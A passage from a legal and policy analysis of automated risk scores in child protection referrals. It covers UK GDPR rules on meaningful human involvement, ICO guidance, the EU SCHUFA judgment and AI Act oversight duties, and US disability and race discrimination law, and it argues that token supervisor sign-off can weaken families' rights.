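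Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. It is significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. Anyone judging whether the human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, and clearly includes risk scoring.

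The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, interprets these terms in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It says a decision can be significant because it affects access to essential public services, and warns that a decision with little effect on most people may seriously affect children. Closing the referral is therefore probably a significant decision. Whether opening an assessment is significant is more arguable, since it may lead only to a visit.

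The table applies the ICO's five tests of meaningful involvement to the supervisor.

| What the person should do or have | The supervisor |
|---|---|
| Review the decision early enough to affect the outcome | Yes, the referral was still open |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Yes |
| Have discretion and authority to change it | On paper, though less so if managers question every override |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Depends on the council; in Allegheny, screeners could not say which data the tool used |
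| Take account of the relevant data and factors | Probably not, since the teacher's account stayed unopened |

The supervisor's click probably doesn't satisfy the test. The council might dispute the last row, because the ICO refers to the data "on which the decision was based" and the supervisor did look at the family record behind the score. But that reading would let a council pass by checking the software's inputs and ignoring everything else it knew about the child.

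The ICO sets no minimum time for a review and requires only that it take place before the decision takes effect. In one of its examples of meaningful review, a manager reviews the records from an automated clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness. Two minutes might be enough for that, but the Douglas County teams took an average of four and a half minutes just to read the current report.

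The ICO also expects a person to meet the tests for every decision. Checking a sample is not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the person took part, and those records could count against the council if they show reviewers routinely agreeing with the system without evidence of genuine assessment. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), a commentary on the earlier law, reports the regulator's view that such decisions may be solely automated in effect. It adds that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for disagreeing.

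If the supervisor's involvement was not meaningful, the council has made a solely automated decision. Under Article 22C, it must then tell the people concerned about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and let them obtain human intervention. This is awkward for a closed referral because the parents may not know that the teacher rang, and telling them could alert a violent partner.

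A stricter rule applies to decisions that use health records, ethnicity and other especially sensitive data. If a council's model used data on parents' addiction treatment, as Allegheny's does, the council could fully automate a significant decision only with the person's explicit consent, or if there were a substantial public interest and the decision was either required or authorised by law or necessary for a contract. Consent is unrealistic in child protection, and it would be hard to argue that the Children Act authorises software to close referrals.

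These rules may change. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that define particular cases as having or lacking meaningful human involvement. The ICO's guidance on automated decision-making is also unfinished, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described it as "forthcoming". The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

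### Official guidance for English social care

Government guidance for social care deals mostly with paperwork. The Department for Education said in its *Government response to the national workload action group report* (2025) that AI could reduce administration and improve "the quality and timeliness of decision-making". It promised a data and digital centre of excellence to gather evidence from councils. One of the reports it published at the same time, the National Workload Action Group's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording*, covers only recording.

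The guidance of 20 November 2026 has a similar emphasis, judging by how ministers presented it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) mentions transcription, summaries, translation, searching case histories and finding gaps in support, but not risk scores. In the same announcement Isabelle Trowler, the Department for Education's chief social worker, said that practitioners' judgement should stay central and that organisations must take responsibility for governing the technology. The Department for Education published a quick guide for practitioners alongside the main document.

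For a council building a risk model, the more specific guidance is still *Develop and use data analytics tools in children's social care*, from 2024. Under it, a team should complete the ethics triage before development begins and answer a set of ethics questions at the end of each phase. A scrutiny group should review the answers, and senior leaders must ensure accountability for decisions. Neither guidance is statutory, so a council would not break the law merely by ignoring it. Ofsted has also published broad principles for how its inspectors look at AI.

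### When the score is itself the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) keeps the older form of Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are explicit consent, a contract that makes the decision necessary, and a law that authorises it with suitable safeguards. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

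In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice widened the meaning of "decision" in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company how it had reached her score, and it gave her only a general outline, saying the details were a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because the bank had refused the loan.

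The court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would owe the person nothing under Article 22.

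The case concerned contracts, but the reasoning could extend to a public agency that refuses to help a family. The court set no percentage threshold for "draws strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

On that standard, a triage score that staff only consult is probably not a decision. In Douglas County, for example, teams changed their minds about only two of 207 referrals. A default like Allegheny's is harder to classify. Staff there investigated about two-thirds of the referrals that the early software flagged, which is well short of almost every case. But a judge might still find that a default only a supervisor can reverse has a strong influence. If an agency hands out support places in order of score, the score is almost certainly the decision.

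If the supervisor works for a Danish municipality, EU rules apply. Under European data protection regulators' guidelines, a decision is solely automated if staff routinely apply the software's output without any real influence on the result, so a two-minute decision made without reading the report would be hard to defend. If colleagues also accept nearly every proposed closure, a court could treat the score itself as the decision, and the municipality would then need a national law authorising it. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but are not bound by it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

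### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest ordinary duties on organisations that supply or use "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential public assistance and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A score that determines which families get support fits this description well.

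A score that guides investigations fits the annex less well, because an investigation is not a service the family has applied for and the annex has no entry for child protection. Another entry covers systems that classify emergency calls, but most referrals are not emergencies. An agency could therefore argue that its hotline tool falls outside the list, even though the tool could do a family more harm than one that allocates parenting classes.

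Some listed systems are not classed as high-risk because they perform only a minor or preparatory task. This exception does not cover risk scores, because the Act treats any listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a concern the Act specifically mentions for systems that recommend decisions. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

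These duties concern the design of the system and the staffing around it, so an agency could breach them even if the supervisor was right about the bruised child. If the software shows a 4 without explaining it and the workload leaves two minutes per referral, the agency would find it very hard to show that it had supported its overseers. But Article 14 does not cancel the closure, so a family wanting the referral looked at again would need another legal route.

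The EU originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act's duties for Annex III systems would apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards were not ready. An agency should check the current text of the Act before relying on the later date. The original text also gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

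### The United States: discrimination law and federal encouragement

No general federal statute requires a person to make a screening decision, so a supervisor's sign-off raises no separate legal question under federal law. State laws, such as Pennsylvania's, determine which referrals staff have discretion over. Federal law prohibits discrimination whether it results from staff decisions or software.

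The Americans with Disabilities Act bars public bodies from discriminating against people because of a disability, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act does the same for programmes that receive federal money. In joint guidance from 2015, the federal justice and health departments told child welfare agencies to treat parents with disabilities individually, relying on facts, not generalisations or stereotypes.

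Suppose instead that a mother's history of psychiatric treatment helps raise her child's score to 19, the software proposes an investigation, and the supervisor accepts the proposal within two minutes. The mother could argue that the county acted on a generalisation about people with her diagnosis, because nobody had asked how her condition affected her care of the child. The county could answer that the investigation was the individual assessment and that the score only prompted it. Her case would be stronger if the county could not show that the psychiatric records made the predictions more accurate. The Justice Department's lawyers were examining this kind of issue in Allegheny.

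Challenges based on race are harder to bring. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. A parent could not prove intent just by showing that a score flagged Black families more often. In April 2025 the president also ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal effects.

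The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) is promoting these tools. The summary of its March 2026 brief describes most agencies' existing questionnaires as slow, prone to human error and poor at prediction. ACF suggests using predictive models to screen hotline calls, supervise investigations and assign staff. It followed the brief with $6 million for pilots, which can also be spent on staff training, governance and evaluation, according to its announcement. ACF later reported that ten jurisdictions had received funding.

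According to FREOPP, the brief repeatedly stresses that models should support professional decisions, not replace them. But it is policy advice, so a parent could not enforce it against a county whose supervisors accepted every default.

### When the required human becomes a formality

Critics of these rules object that the required human can become a formality. They argue that an agency under pressure can give a supervisor two minutes to decide, then blame them if a child is hurt. In a draft impact assessment from May 2026, the regulator reported signs of this problem, with evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026).

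The UK rules also give councils an incentive to classify automated decisions as human ones. The safeguards in Article 22C apply only to solely automated decisions, and the council itself first judges which decisions those are. If it counts the supervisor's click as a human decision, it need not tell the family that the decision was automated, and the family has no reason to challenge the classification. Token human approval can therefore leave a family with fewer rights in practice than an openly automated decision would.

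Defenders can reply that token human review does not satisfy the law. Under the ICO's draft tests, the bruised child's family would be entitled to the safeguards regardless of what the council had written in its log. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, concludes that other duties often require human review and transparency even for decisions outside Article 22, and that the review should be timely, meaningful and competent. Human review can also be real in practice, since Allegheny's screeners corrected many scores that were too low.

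The reply is right about what the law requires but weaker on enforcement, because somebody has to find the token decisions. Families rarely learn that a score existed, so few will complain. The override rate doesn't help an auditor much either, because a supervisor who accepts 95% of proposals may be careless or may be receiving good proposals. The auditor would have to read a sample of accepted referrals and look for facts that should have changed the decision. In the bruised child's case, those facts were in the account that the supervisor did not open.
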